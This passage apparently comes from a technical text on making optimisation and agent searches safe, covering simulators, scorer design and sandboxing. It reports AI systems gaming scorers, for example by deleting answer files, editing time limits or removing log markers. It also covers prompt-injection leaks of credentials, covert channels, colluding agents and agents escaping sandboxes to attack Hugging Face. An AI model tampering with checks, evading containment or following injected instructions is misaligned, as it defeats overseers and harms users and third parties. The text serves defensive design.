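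The estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar states, where they matter most. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained 20 networks and, in most experiments, stopped the attempt if any network's estimate was too low. A simulated arm that had to push a puck to a target reached the same reward as an ordinary learner with half as many manual resets. A simulated cheetah running along a clifftop needed about a tenth as many resets and ended with a higher reward, partly because it spent less time stuck at the bottom of the cliff.

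The remaining resets are the method's main weakness. The reset policy can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until the robot has needed rescuing from that state or a similar one. It also treats all rescues alike, whether the robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a glass. And returning to the starting position doesn't reverse wear, just as rest didn't restore the speed of the overheated chips. The method saves people a lot of work when they can repair every failure, but it doesn't make a substrate harmless when some failures can't be repaired.

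*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) adds an actual rollback. For each state and action, the program tracks how often the learner gets back to that state within a fixed number of steps, and penalises actions from which the learner rarely returns. If an action turns out much worse than expected, the program puts the learner back where it was. In CliffWalking, a standard grid-world test, the method cut the number of falls by more than 99.8% and raised the average reward by 55%. Tests with parts of the method removed showed that the rollback was the crucial component.

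In a simulated grid world, one line of code can undo a fall from a cliff by resetting the learner to its previous square, but if a physical robot falls, someone has to retrieve it.

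## Searching in a simulation and releasing the result

Nobody has to retrieve a robot that falls off a cliff in a simulator, so engineers often let candidates act on a model or a copy before they touch the real thing. Whatever a candidate $c$ does there, the real machine stays in its state $s$:

$$T_{\text{test}}(s,c) = \{s\} \quad \text{for every } c \in C.$$

This holds even if the simulator is badly wrong about the world, as long as the candidate can't get out of the computer that runs it. But the purpose of the search is to find a winner, $c^*$, that somebody will use. Using it is harmless only if

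$$T_{\text{use}}(s,c^*) \subseteq R$$

for every state $s$ in which it may run, and this depends on the real world, not the simulator. For example, the aircraft-braking software that got a perfect score because its force overflowed to zero was harmless to test. On a real carrier, it would have applied an enormous force to the aircraft and its pilot.

The main advantage of searching in a simulator is that engineers only have to argue that the winning design is harmless to use. They can spend days checking one design, but they couldn't do that for 250,000. They typically build the simulator, search in it, check the winner by some other means, release it in stages, and keep the old system ready to take over.

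### What a model leaves out

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses *reality gap* to mean the difference between a simulated environment and the real one. For example, most robot simulators treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid, although real ones bend. Simulators also rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load, making the real motors weaker than the simulated ones.

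The *performance gap* is the resulting difference in a policy's score. If $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward of policy $\pi$, then

$$G(\pi) = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|.$$

A small performance gap doesn't show that a policy is safe, because $J$ is an average and rare disasters may barely change it. A limit on average cost has the same problem.

The discoveries a search can make also depend on what the model leaves out. McMillan, Blodget and Guccione's *VirtexDS* describes a software model of Xilinx's Virtex chips, which a bad bitstream could short-circuit. The model reads the same bitstream as the chip and can identify configurations that would damage real hardware. It took three person-months to write and has 2,351 lines of code. One evolvable-hardware project had been running its searches on a real Virtex board, often for days at a time. With the simulator, it could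 run several searches at once on ordinary workstations.

Every signal in the VirtexDS simulator is either 0 or 1, and the first version assumed that all delays were equal. By default, the simulator also skips brief glitches, which saved about 37% of the work in tests. Evolution in this model could never have found Thompson's tone discriminator, which depended on the analogue behaviour of a real chip. It might instead find a circuit that works only if all delays are equal, which would fail on the chip. The model also represents a circuit as a network of lookup tables and one-bit stores and omits heat and supply voltage, so a legal circuit that draws too much power would look normal.

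### How a search finds the errors

Simulator errors matter more in a search than in ordinary use, because selection favours any candidate whose score they raise. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 triggers a bug that gives it a perfect score. A designer who tests 100 random candidates both in the simulator and on the real machine has a 99% chance of missing the bug. A search through 250,000 random candidates would trigger it about 25 times and rank those candidates first.

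Lehman and colleagues collected many such cases. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that swam, walked and jumped. His simulator calculated movement in small time steps, which worked well for ordinary motion but built up errors when something moved fast. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the errors propelled them through the water at impossible speeds. Some jumpers knocked two corners of their bodies together, which triggered a bug that threw them into the air.

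Another simulator, for soft robots, saved computing time by taking larger time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the creatures to a few cells. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator corrected this by pushing them upwards. The push added energy, which made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

Fixing the bugs sometimes works, as it did for Sims, whose creatures went on to evolve realistic ways of moving. William Punch and a group of physicists had less success when they searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists changed their model to forbid this, the search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

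Long use doesn't show that a program is free of such errors either. An evolved player of the Atari game Q\*bert found a bug that let it raise the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. People had played the game for decades, but its original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

These winning candidates did no harm because nobody built them. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy that exploits simulator errors can endanger the robot, its surroundings and people nearby once it is transferred to a real robot.

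### Randomizing the simulator

One defence is to search in many slightly different simulators. At the start of each trial, the simulator sets uncertain quantities, such as friction, to random values within a range and doesn't give the candidate those values. To get a high average score, a candidate has to work across most of the range.

The earlier car, approaching a wall at 15 m/s, needs 28.1 metres to stop if its brakes deliver only 4 m/s². If the simulated brakes deliver anything from 4 to 5 m/s², a candidate has to start braking at least 28.1 metres from the wall to stop in every trial. But if the real brakes deliver only 3 m/s², a candidate that starts braking at 28.1 metres hits the wall at 7.5 m/s.

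Even inside the range, a candidate can have a good average score and still crash in some trials. If all values between 4 and 5 are equally likely, a candidate that starts braking at 28 metres crashes in just under 2% of trials. A small reward for arriving sooner could outweigh those crashes in the average.

Randomization also covers only the quantities the designer thought to vary. Varying the density of the water, for example, would not have fixed the calculation error that Sims's swimmers exploited. Randomizing over wider ranges covers more possibilities but favours slow and cautious candidates, as a shield that allows for weak brakes does.

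### Controlling plasma in a tokamak

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma hot enough for nuclear fusion. Physicists often stretch the plasma vertically to improve its performance, but a stretched plasma that drifts up or down keeps accelerating unless the magnets push it back. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* that such drifts can threaten the machine's structure. Of 251 experiments on their machine, 95 ended in a sudden loss of control, and vertical drift caused 77% of these. So a learner that starts with random actions can't train on the real machine.

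In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network in simulation to control the plasma in TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The network reads magnetic sensors and sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times per second. They ran 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel, and training usually took one to three days. The network then controlled the real plasma without further tuning.

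Several precautions made this possible. Degrave and colleagues built the machine's delays, sensor noise and voltage errors into the simulation. They also varied the plasma's pressure, electrical resistance and current profile within ranges taken from earlier experiments. Where they knew the simulator was inaccurate, they used penalties or stopped the trial to discourage the learner from entering those conditions. For example, TCV's power supplies can get stuck when a coil's current changes direction, so a penalty for currents near zero taught the learner to raise the voltage and get through the change quickly.

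In a basic test on TCV, the network had to change the plasma's current, shape and position. The goal was to keep the current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and the shape within 2 centimetres. The typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) reports up to 65% better shape accuracy in simulation and at least three times faster training. Its new experiments on TCV support the simulated results.

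Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, found that controllers for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, lost precision in conditions that their training had not covered. In one experiment with stronger heating than the reference case, the controller kept the centre of the plasma on target, but the outer edge moved much closer to the wall. The team then changed how the simulation treated temperature and density, and trained new controllers that kept the shape within 1.5 centimetres of its target and the centre within 1 centimetre.

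Simulation can also show where a controller is likely to fail. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, tested a controller on 1,024 simulated start-ups of the Chinese tokamak EAST. The controller reached the end with the right kind of plasma in 58% of them, but in only 28% of those with the highest target currents. Operators could use such results to rule out targets that fail even in simulation, though targets that succeed still need testing on the real machine.

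### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

Google's Borg system assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are idle, no new job can use those processors. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) used Google DeepMind's code-rewriting system to search for a better way of choosing machines. They tested candidates in a simulator that used records of past jobs and capacity in Google's data centres.

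The winning rule fits in a few lines of code. If a job would take a share $p$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a share $m$ of its free memory, the machine's score is

$$-\left(p + m + \frac{m}{p} + \frac{p}{m}\right).$$

The last two terms penalise an imbalance between the two shares. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, because the job would take half of each. One with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free scores about −4.9. The job goes to the first machine, unless one of Borg's other goals outweighs this score.

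Novikov and colleagues tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then introduced it across all of Google's data centres. Later measurements confirmed the simulated results. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. By May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

The simulator showed that the rule was better, but the main safeguard was that the rule only ranks machines Borg has already found able to run the job. A bad rule could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine without enough memory. This is another example of closure, and it would have held even if the simulator had been wrong. Engineers could also read the rule's code, which was one reason Novikov and colleagues preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. They don't mention introducing the rule gradually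 or planning how to go back to the old one, though both would have added protection with little effort.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes further uses but gives no new figure for scheduling. One use was in Google's Spanner database, where AlphaEvolve improved the rules for reorganising stored data and so cut extra writing by 20%. According to Google's Nawalgaria, AlphaEvolve has been generally available to Google Cloud customers since July 2026. Customers who use it on their own systems need their own limits on what a winning program can do.

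### Simulated tools for language-model agents

An AI agent that sends emails and makes payments needs simulated services to practise on. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, introduced ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate these services. If the bicycle shop's agent tries to pay a supplier €200, the model writes a plausible receipt and no money moves. A second model judges whether the agent did anything dangerous. Since nobody has to program each service, testing a new one is quick. The original benchmark had 144 test cases and 36 sets of tools.

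Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would also be failures in the real world. The rest were false alarms. The figure doesn't cover dangerous behaviour that the test misses, which matters more to somebody about to release an agent.

A language model may also contradict itself, for example by confirming the payment and later reporting an unchanged bank balance. A hand-written simulation with its own small database avoids this but takes longer to build. The most faithful option for the shop's own software is a second copy of the real system. That copy must not contain working passwords or payment details, or a test may have real effects.

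### Releasing the winner

Before release, the winning candidate needs a check that doesn't share the search's weaknesses. A second simulator with different code is unlikely to have the same bugs. Testing on data not used in the search, as in the AlphaEvolve case, can show whether a rule works well only on past workloads.

A winner may also behave differently in the test than after release. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria with self-copying programs. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that copied faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test's unchanging inputs and stop copying while it lasted. Ofria then gave the test the same mix of inputs as the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up copying, and the programs evolved to perform them only some of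 the time, so some passed by luck. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates in the normal environment and removing the faster programs there.

Monitoring therefore has to continue after release, and releasing in stages limits the damage if a problem appears. Subbotin and colleagues first ran their controller on DIII-D for half a second, with the machine's fast stabilisation system still on. In the next experiment they ran it for three seconds and switched that system off partway through. They tested at the end of experiments to avoid disturbing other research.

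Short trials miss rare failures, so either the later stages must be long enough to reveal the failures that matter, or the consequences of a failure must be small.

Xing and colleagues also let their simulator-trained controller run only for a fixed period, such as 200 milliseconds, before returning control to the standard system. In more than ten experiments, it kept the plasma stable while it was in control. Its errors were typically 1 to 5 millimetres, about the same as the standard controller's. But in one experiment, the plasma current began to fall halfway through, and the controller became less accurate because the plasma no longer matched the model used in training.

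In that experiment, the plasma also moved a lot after the standard system took back control. Xing and colleagues don't attribute this to the new controller, but it shows that switching back doesn't guarantee a stable plasma. The switch has to happen before the plasma drifts too far for the backup controller to stabilize it.

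## Keeping candidates from changing their own score

A candidate that harms nothing outside the search can still ruin the search itself. Lehman and colleagues describe a program-repair experiment that scored each candidate by how closely its output matched the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores although their programs were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the text files, and the scoring code handled missing files in a way that gave that candidate and all its peers full marks.

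Restoring the files from a backup is easy, but repairing the search is harder. When every candidate has the same perfect score, selection picks parents at random. Even a single false score does damage, because the candidate with that score leaves extra offspring and displaces candidates with accurate scores. Strictly speaking, every candidate bred after the first false score is suspect, so the researchers have to return to the population before it.

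If the optimizer is a reinforcement learner, a false score also changes the learner. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. The operators would then have to restore an earlier copy of the model as well.

### Tampering with a scorer and exploiting a bad one

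Many searches compute a score of the form

$$\text{score}(c) = f\big(y(c),\, D\big),$$

where $y(c)$ is what candidate $c$ produces, $D$ is the reference data and $f$ is the scoring rule. A candidate tampers with the scorer if it changes $f$, $D$ or the recorded result. It exploits a bad rule if it leaves all of these alone and produces something that scores well without being any good.

Lehman and colleagues also describe a search that was supposed to repair a sorting program. The scoring rule checked whether the output numbers were in order. The winning candidate always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. Isolating the scorer would not have helped, because the candidate never touched it. The rule also has to check that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

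Both problems occurred in FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions by having a language model rewrite programs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Alex Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, describing them. Some programs returned vectors whose entries were all the same, which triggered edge cases in the scoring rule. FunSearch also found the correct answer in memory and changed it to one that was easier to match. Novikov thinks searches over executable code are probably more prone to such problems than searches over more restricted objects. A formula made only of arithmetic, for example, cannot refer to the scorer's memory.

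The distinction is less clear when the scorer is a language model, because a candidate's text can affect how the scorer judges it. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, in which one model wrote programming puzzles and a second labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments to simple puzzles that listed advanced skills, and the second model repeated them in its labels. Most of the labels were false, but they made the archive appear varied. The researchers solved the problem by showing the second model only the solution's code, without comments.

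### Limits and records within the candidate's reach

*The AI Scientist* (2024) presents a system that proposes ideas for machine-learning research, runs the experiments and writes papers about them. Sakana AI developed it with two universities. Dharna and colleagues report that when some experiments exceeded the two-hour limit for running code, the system tried to raise the limit to four hours instead of making its code faster. In another run, it added a command that made its script relaunch itself repeatedly until it crashed.

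Extra time doesn't change the scoring rule, but scores can't be compared when one candidate gets twice as much computation as the others. The developers found these attempts easy to spot and fix. The underlying mistake was keeping the time limit in code the system could edit. A timer outside the sandbox would have stopped the experiment after two hours, whatever that code contained.

The Darwin Gödel Machine defeated a check for faked tool output. The language model behind its agents sometimes wrote a fake record of running software tests instead of running them, so Zhang and colleagues set up a search for agents that didn't do this. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its software put special markers in the log. An agent lost points if the markers also appeared in text the model had written itself, because that meant the model was imitating a tool's output.

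One agent in this search scored 1.67 out of 2. Another, agent 114, got a perfect score, but it had removed the code that logged the markers, so the check would have found nothing even if the model was still inventing results.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents while they rewrote themselves, and found that cheating was more frequent without this precaution. But agent 114 could defeat the check without seeing it, because the check relied on a log produced by code that the agent could edit. A safer design would run each tool call in a separate program and record it there.

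### How often language models cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios. The table shows eight of the models. The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA, and the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

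| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

According to Faisal, these figures include cases of crossing a boundary and of reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, as well as tampering with a scorer. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

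Even at the lowest rate, 0.8% per trial, a search of 80 trials has a 47% chance of at least one case of cheating ($1-0.992^{80}$). The main runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine had 80 trials each.

Telling models not to cheat helps, but it isn't enough. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without instructions about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. Adding a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning that cheating meant failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and a prompt against cheating made four models cheat more. The remaining cheating shifted from looking up solutions on the internet towards probing the test's infrastructure, which a designer has to block by other means.

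Measured rates of cheating also depend on how well researchers detect it. Britain's AI Security Institute had a language model review the full record of each run, and treats its results as lower bounds because the reviewer may miss cases. Asking the models about their own cheating can't replace this kind of review, since *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, in The Next Web, reports that when the Institute asked the five models it tested, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

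Traps can make cheating detection more reliable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into ordinary computing tasks so that software can recognise when an agent takes one. A search could use a similar decoy, such as a file of wrong answers, because a candidate that reproduces them has almost certainly copied them. Traps catch only the kinds of cheating they were designed for, so they can't replace a well-protected scorer.

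### One candidate's route to its score

A search is safer if candidates can't reach the scorer at any point. Suppose a search for a way to repair a sorting program tests a candidate on 200 lists of numbers, and the candidate deletes every file it can.

1. The system starts a fresh sandbox from a saved image and adds candidate 137's code. The sandbox contains nothing from earlier candidates.
2. It supplies the 200 lists as read-only files. The correct answers stay on a second machine.
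3. Candidate 137 runs. It deletes its own temporary files but can't delete the lists. A timer outside the sandbox stops it after ten seconds.
4. The system ends every process that the candidate started and only then collects its output. It accepts one file of limited size that contains only numbers.
5. The scorer on the second machine compares the file with the correct answers. It treats the file as data and never runs any of it. Candidate 137 has produced no sorted lists, so it scores zero.
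6. The scorer sends the optimizer a single number. It also adds the candidate's code, output and score to an append-only log, in which nobody can change or delete earlier entries.
7. The system destroys the sandbox, and candidate 138 starts from the same saved image.

Candidate 137 has damaged only its own sandbox, and its peers' scores are unaffected. If the scorer can't find the correct answers, it should stop the search instead of assigning a score. That rule alone would have prevented the false perfect scores in the program-repair experiment.

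The scorer waits until the candidate has stopped, because a running candidate might change its output during scoring. When the score depends on speed or energy use, an instrument outside the sandbox has to measure the candidate while it runs, and the candidate should have no way to write to that instrument.

The saved image needs checking too. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes an accidental leak of test answers in the software for *Hyperagents*, the successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. Removing the version history from the agent's container fixed the leak. The models in the original experiments may never have exploited it, but a stronger model might, so the designer should repeat the check whenever the model changes. The US standards agency NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it wasn't supposed to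 have.

Hidden tests must also be free of patterns. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which simulated creatures had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers always presented the two alternately, and networks evolved that ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating. Randomizing the order solved the problem.

An append-only log preserves evidence of cheating, but someone still has to find it. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes a test that Meta built from 169 records of AI research agents that cheated. The records average 264 commands, typically only one of which is the cheat. The best model scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many of the cheating commands it found with how many of the commands it flagged were cheats. Most models scored below 53. Logs are therefore more useful for investigating a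 suspicious score than for catching every false one.

The scorer is part of the trusted base, so its code should be short and its inputs simple. Agents may attack it deliberately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents in the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident worked together on a general way to fool or tamper with a scorer.

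### How hidden tests wear out

Even a perfectly protected scorer reveals some information about the hidden answers, because the score depends on them. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the optimizer receives the number of correct answers. Changing one answer raises the score if the new answer is correct and lowers it if the old one was. After 101 scores, the optimizer can determine all 100 answers without solving any of the questions. Mutation and selection can do much the same, without any intent to cheat, by keeping each change that raises the score.

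Luck can also inflate a candidate's score. If 250,000 candidates guess at random, the best of them will probably get about 72 of the 100 questions right, although each would average 50 on a new test.

The Darwin Gödel Machine may show a mild case of this. In the search on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, Zhang and colleagues scored agents on up to 50 tasks. The best agent solved 38.0% of those but only 30.7% of the full set. The 50 tasks don't seem to have been easier, because the original agent solved 14.0% of them and 14.2% of the full set. With so few tasks, chance can easily produce a gap of 7 points, and a search tends to select agents that got lucky. Most of the improvement was real, though. An agent that had evolved on SWE-bench, without seeing Polyglot, solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks.

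A designer can slow the wear by returning less information. Suppose the scorer sends the optimizer at most $b$ bits over the whole search. There are then at most $2^b$ different sequences of replies, so a given optimizer can arrive at no more than $2^b$ different winners. If the test has $n$ randomly chosen pass-or-fail tasks, the chance that the winner's score exceeds its true success rate by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

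$$2^b\, e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 1,000 tasks and a permitted error of 10 percentage points, the exponential is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. The scorer can send at most 24 bits if the chance of a larger error is to stay below 5%. That allows 24 yes-or-no replies, or two exact scores of about 10 bits each. The same guarantee for 250,000 arbitrary yes-or-no replies would need about 8.7 million tasks.

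Far fewer tasks are needed if the scorer replies "yes" only when a candidate beats the previous record by at least 5 percentage points. A score that starts at zero can rise by that much at most 20 times, so nearly all of the 250,000 replies are "no". Together, the replies carry only about 298 bits, and about 10,500 tasks are enough. But the search gets no credit for small improvements.

These are worst-case figures, and tests stay reliable for longer in an ordinary search. A practical compromise is to guide the search with one set of tests, replace some of them regularly, and keep another set for a single use at the end. If the winner does badly on the final set, the designer can't keep adjusting the search and reusing that set, because it would become unreliable too.

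Tests can also leak into a language model's training data before the search begins. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason.

### When the search can change its own code

All of this assumes that a candidate can't edit the search itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents are fixed. *Hyperagents* lets agents rewrite the procedure that produces new agents. In its main experiments, the evaluation and the method for choosing parents stay fixed, but the paper notes that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to change those too. It also reports preliminary tests in which the system tried to improve how it chooses parents.

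Letting candidates change the rule for choosing parents can waste the search's time if the new rule is bad, but the scores stay correct, so people can still identify the best agent. If a candidate can change the evaluation, a high score is no longer evidence that the agent is good.

A designer can still let the system propose changes to the search by treating each proposal as a candidate. The old and new versions of the search run in separate sandboxes with the same amount of computation, and a scorer outside both sandboxes compares the agents they produce. Each version should run several times because a single result could be due to luck, but repeated runs are slow. A single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, so running each version five times in sequence would take 20 weeks.

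The outside scorer must be something neither version can change. If the system can propose changes to that scorer, something else must judge them, and the chain of judges must end with something the system can't edit. That could be a person who reviews each change to the scorer and then rescores old candidates from the log to see which results changed.

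## AI agents that look for gaps in the boundary

A scorer on a second machine is safe only as long as candidates stay in their sandbox. Computer scientists have studied how to confine programs since at least 1973, when Butler Lampson published *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. Suppose a customer runs somebody else's program on private data, for example to calculate income tax. The confinement problem is how to stop the program from passing that data to the program's owner.

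Some of the routes are obvious, such as a file that the owner can read. Others are a normal part of the service, such as a bill to the owner, where the program can hide data in the last digits of the amount. Lampson called a third kind *covert channels*, which nobody meant to carry information. For example, a program can use the processor heavily for one second and sit idle the next, and another program on the same machine can read the pattern of slowdowns as ones and zeros.

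Even a slow covert channel can do harm. At one bit per five-second trial, a 128-bit encryption key leaks in less than 11 minutes. Lampson's remedy is to let the customer decide in advance what goes through such a channel. For example, a sandbox could return every result after exactly ten seconds, so that the running time carries no information. If candidates need two seconds on average, the search would take five times as long.

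Lampson also gave the rule that if a confined program may call another program, the designer must either trust the second program or confine it too.

### Flaws that somebody is looking for

A perfect boundary would contain an AI agent that reasons about it as well as it contains random mutation. But real boundaries have flaws, and an agent may find a rare flaw that random mutation is unlikely to hit.

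Suppose an escape requires three separate flaws, and a random trial has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting each. If finding one flaw doesn't raise the score, a blind search has to hit all three in the same trial, and the chance of that is one in $10^{18}$. An agent that recognises the first flaw can record it and look for the second. Even if it guessed at random, it would need only about 3 million attempts to find all three. It can do much better by reading manuals, error messages and the sandbox's source code.

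Agents can also work out where they are. In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, Britain's AI Security Institute describes putting the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the Institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the Institute's research. A harm model written for mutation would probably omit this kind of leak.

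### Hard limits around Claude

In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described how the company limits the damage its Claude models can do as agents. At first, Claude Code, its programming agent, could read files freely but asked the user for permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network.

Users approved about 93% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users approved dangerous ones. But Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them.

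Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the operating system enforces the limits. Claude Code can still read files, but it can write only inside the project's folder, and its network access is off by default. Because it can work freely within these limits, it asks for permission 84% less often.

Anthropic also built a classifier model that judges each proposed action and automatically approves routine ones. It misses about 17% of the actions that go beyond what the user wanted. If the misses are independent, an agent that attempts 20 such actions gets at least one through about 98% of the time. Anthropic therefore recommends the classifier as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not as a substitute for one.

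A hard limit doesn't require anyone to judge each action. If a password never enters the sandbox, no candidate can send it anywhere, whether because of a mistake, an attacker's instructions or a plan of its own. In Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. The machine receives only a token with limited permissions for that session, and revoking it doesn't affect the user's own access.

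Anthropic chose different isolation for each product, depending partly on whether users can judge what the agent is doing.

| Product | Where the code runs | What it can reach | Can the user judge its commands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Temporary files that last for one session | No need |
| Claude Code | A sandbox on the user's computer | The user's files, but it can change only the project's | Usually, because most users are developers |
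| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders that the user selects | Often not |

Cowork can also open a folder in a mode that lets Claude change files but not delete them. Claude can still replace a file's contents with nonsense, so the user also needs a backup.

The virtual machine also caused problems. In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside it, so the product stopped working if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the machine. Their administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but these don't provide live monitoring.

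#### Harm along permitted routes

Two of the failures that taught Anthropic the most happened through routes that its limits allowed. In one, an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending the employee's credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, checking whether Claude was following the user's wishes would not have caught the problem. Keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach or blocking the outside address would have prevented the leak, whatever the user asked for.

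The other failure involved Cowork, which has to contact Anthropic's own servers to function. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload the user's documents to another person's account on those servers. The sandbox allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the list of permitted addresses. Anthropic's fix also checks whose account a request uses.

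Several earlier flaws in Claude Code arose because the program read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so a malicious project could act before the user answered. Sandbox designers can make the same mistake if they process a candidate's files before the limits are in place.

Anthropic found that standard components such as gVisor held up, while the parts it had built itself failed. Standard components have survived years of attacks, which is evidence of their security that a newly written component lacks.

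### Every allowed service joins the trusted base

Anthropic used to think of its list of permitted addresses as a list of destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a grant of capabilities, because a candidate that can contact a service may be able to use all of that service's functions.

Suppose a sandbox blocks the internet but lets candidates fetch software packages from an internal server, which downloads them from the internet. If a candidate can get the server to fetch something else, the candidate has internet access, even though the sandbox's rules are all working. The server therefore belongs to the trusted base. Under Lampson's rule about calling other programs, so does any further service that a candidate can reach through the server, unless something trustworthy stands in between.

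A designer can remove the server from the trusted base by copying the packages onto a read-only disk before the search starts. Candidates that need a missing package then fail, but a few practice runs should show which packages they usually need. The designer could instead connect the server to the internet only when no candidates are running. This keeps the packages up to date, but a candidate that takes over the server could leave a program there that waits for the connection, so the operators would have to rebuild the server from a clean copy before each update.

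### Candidates that share state

Suppose candidate A can read a private file but can't send anything out, while candidate B can send messages but can't read the file. A designer who tests each in a fresh sandbox finds both harmless. But if they share a folder, A can copy the file there and B can send it.

The formal condition covers this case, but only if the state includes the folder. Let $s$ be the clean state and $s'$ the state after A has copied the file. Then

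$$T(s,A) \subseteq R, \qquad T(s,B) \subseteq R, \qquad \text{but} \qquad T(s',B) \not\subseteq R.$$

The state $s'$ is still recoverable, because the operators can delete the copy. But the substrate fails the condition, because B can do irreversible damage from $s'$, which the designer never tested.

Resetting each sandbox after a trial doesn't clear a shared folder outside it. A shared package server, cache or log poses the same problem if one candidate can write something there that another can read.

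In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested agents that were supposed to work separately. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. A group of 1,200 contains 719,400 pairs and about 287 million groups of three, so no designer could test every combination. It is much easier to remove the shared storage, or at least to give each candidate its own copy.

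### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents got out of their sandboxes while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with many of their usual safeguards off. The sandboxes blocked direct internet access but could reach an internal package server, which the agents used to exchange messages and get onto the internet. They then broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test.

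The technical report from OpenAI shows how many warnings came first.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No effective action |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff let the test continue |
| July 4–5 | The package server failed under the agents' traffic | Staff took it offline, blocked known weaknesses and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
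| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect it |
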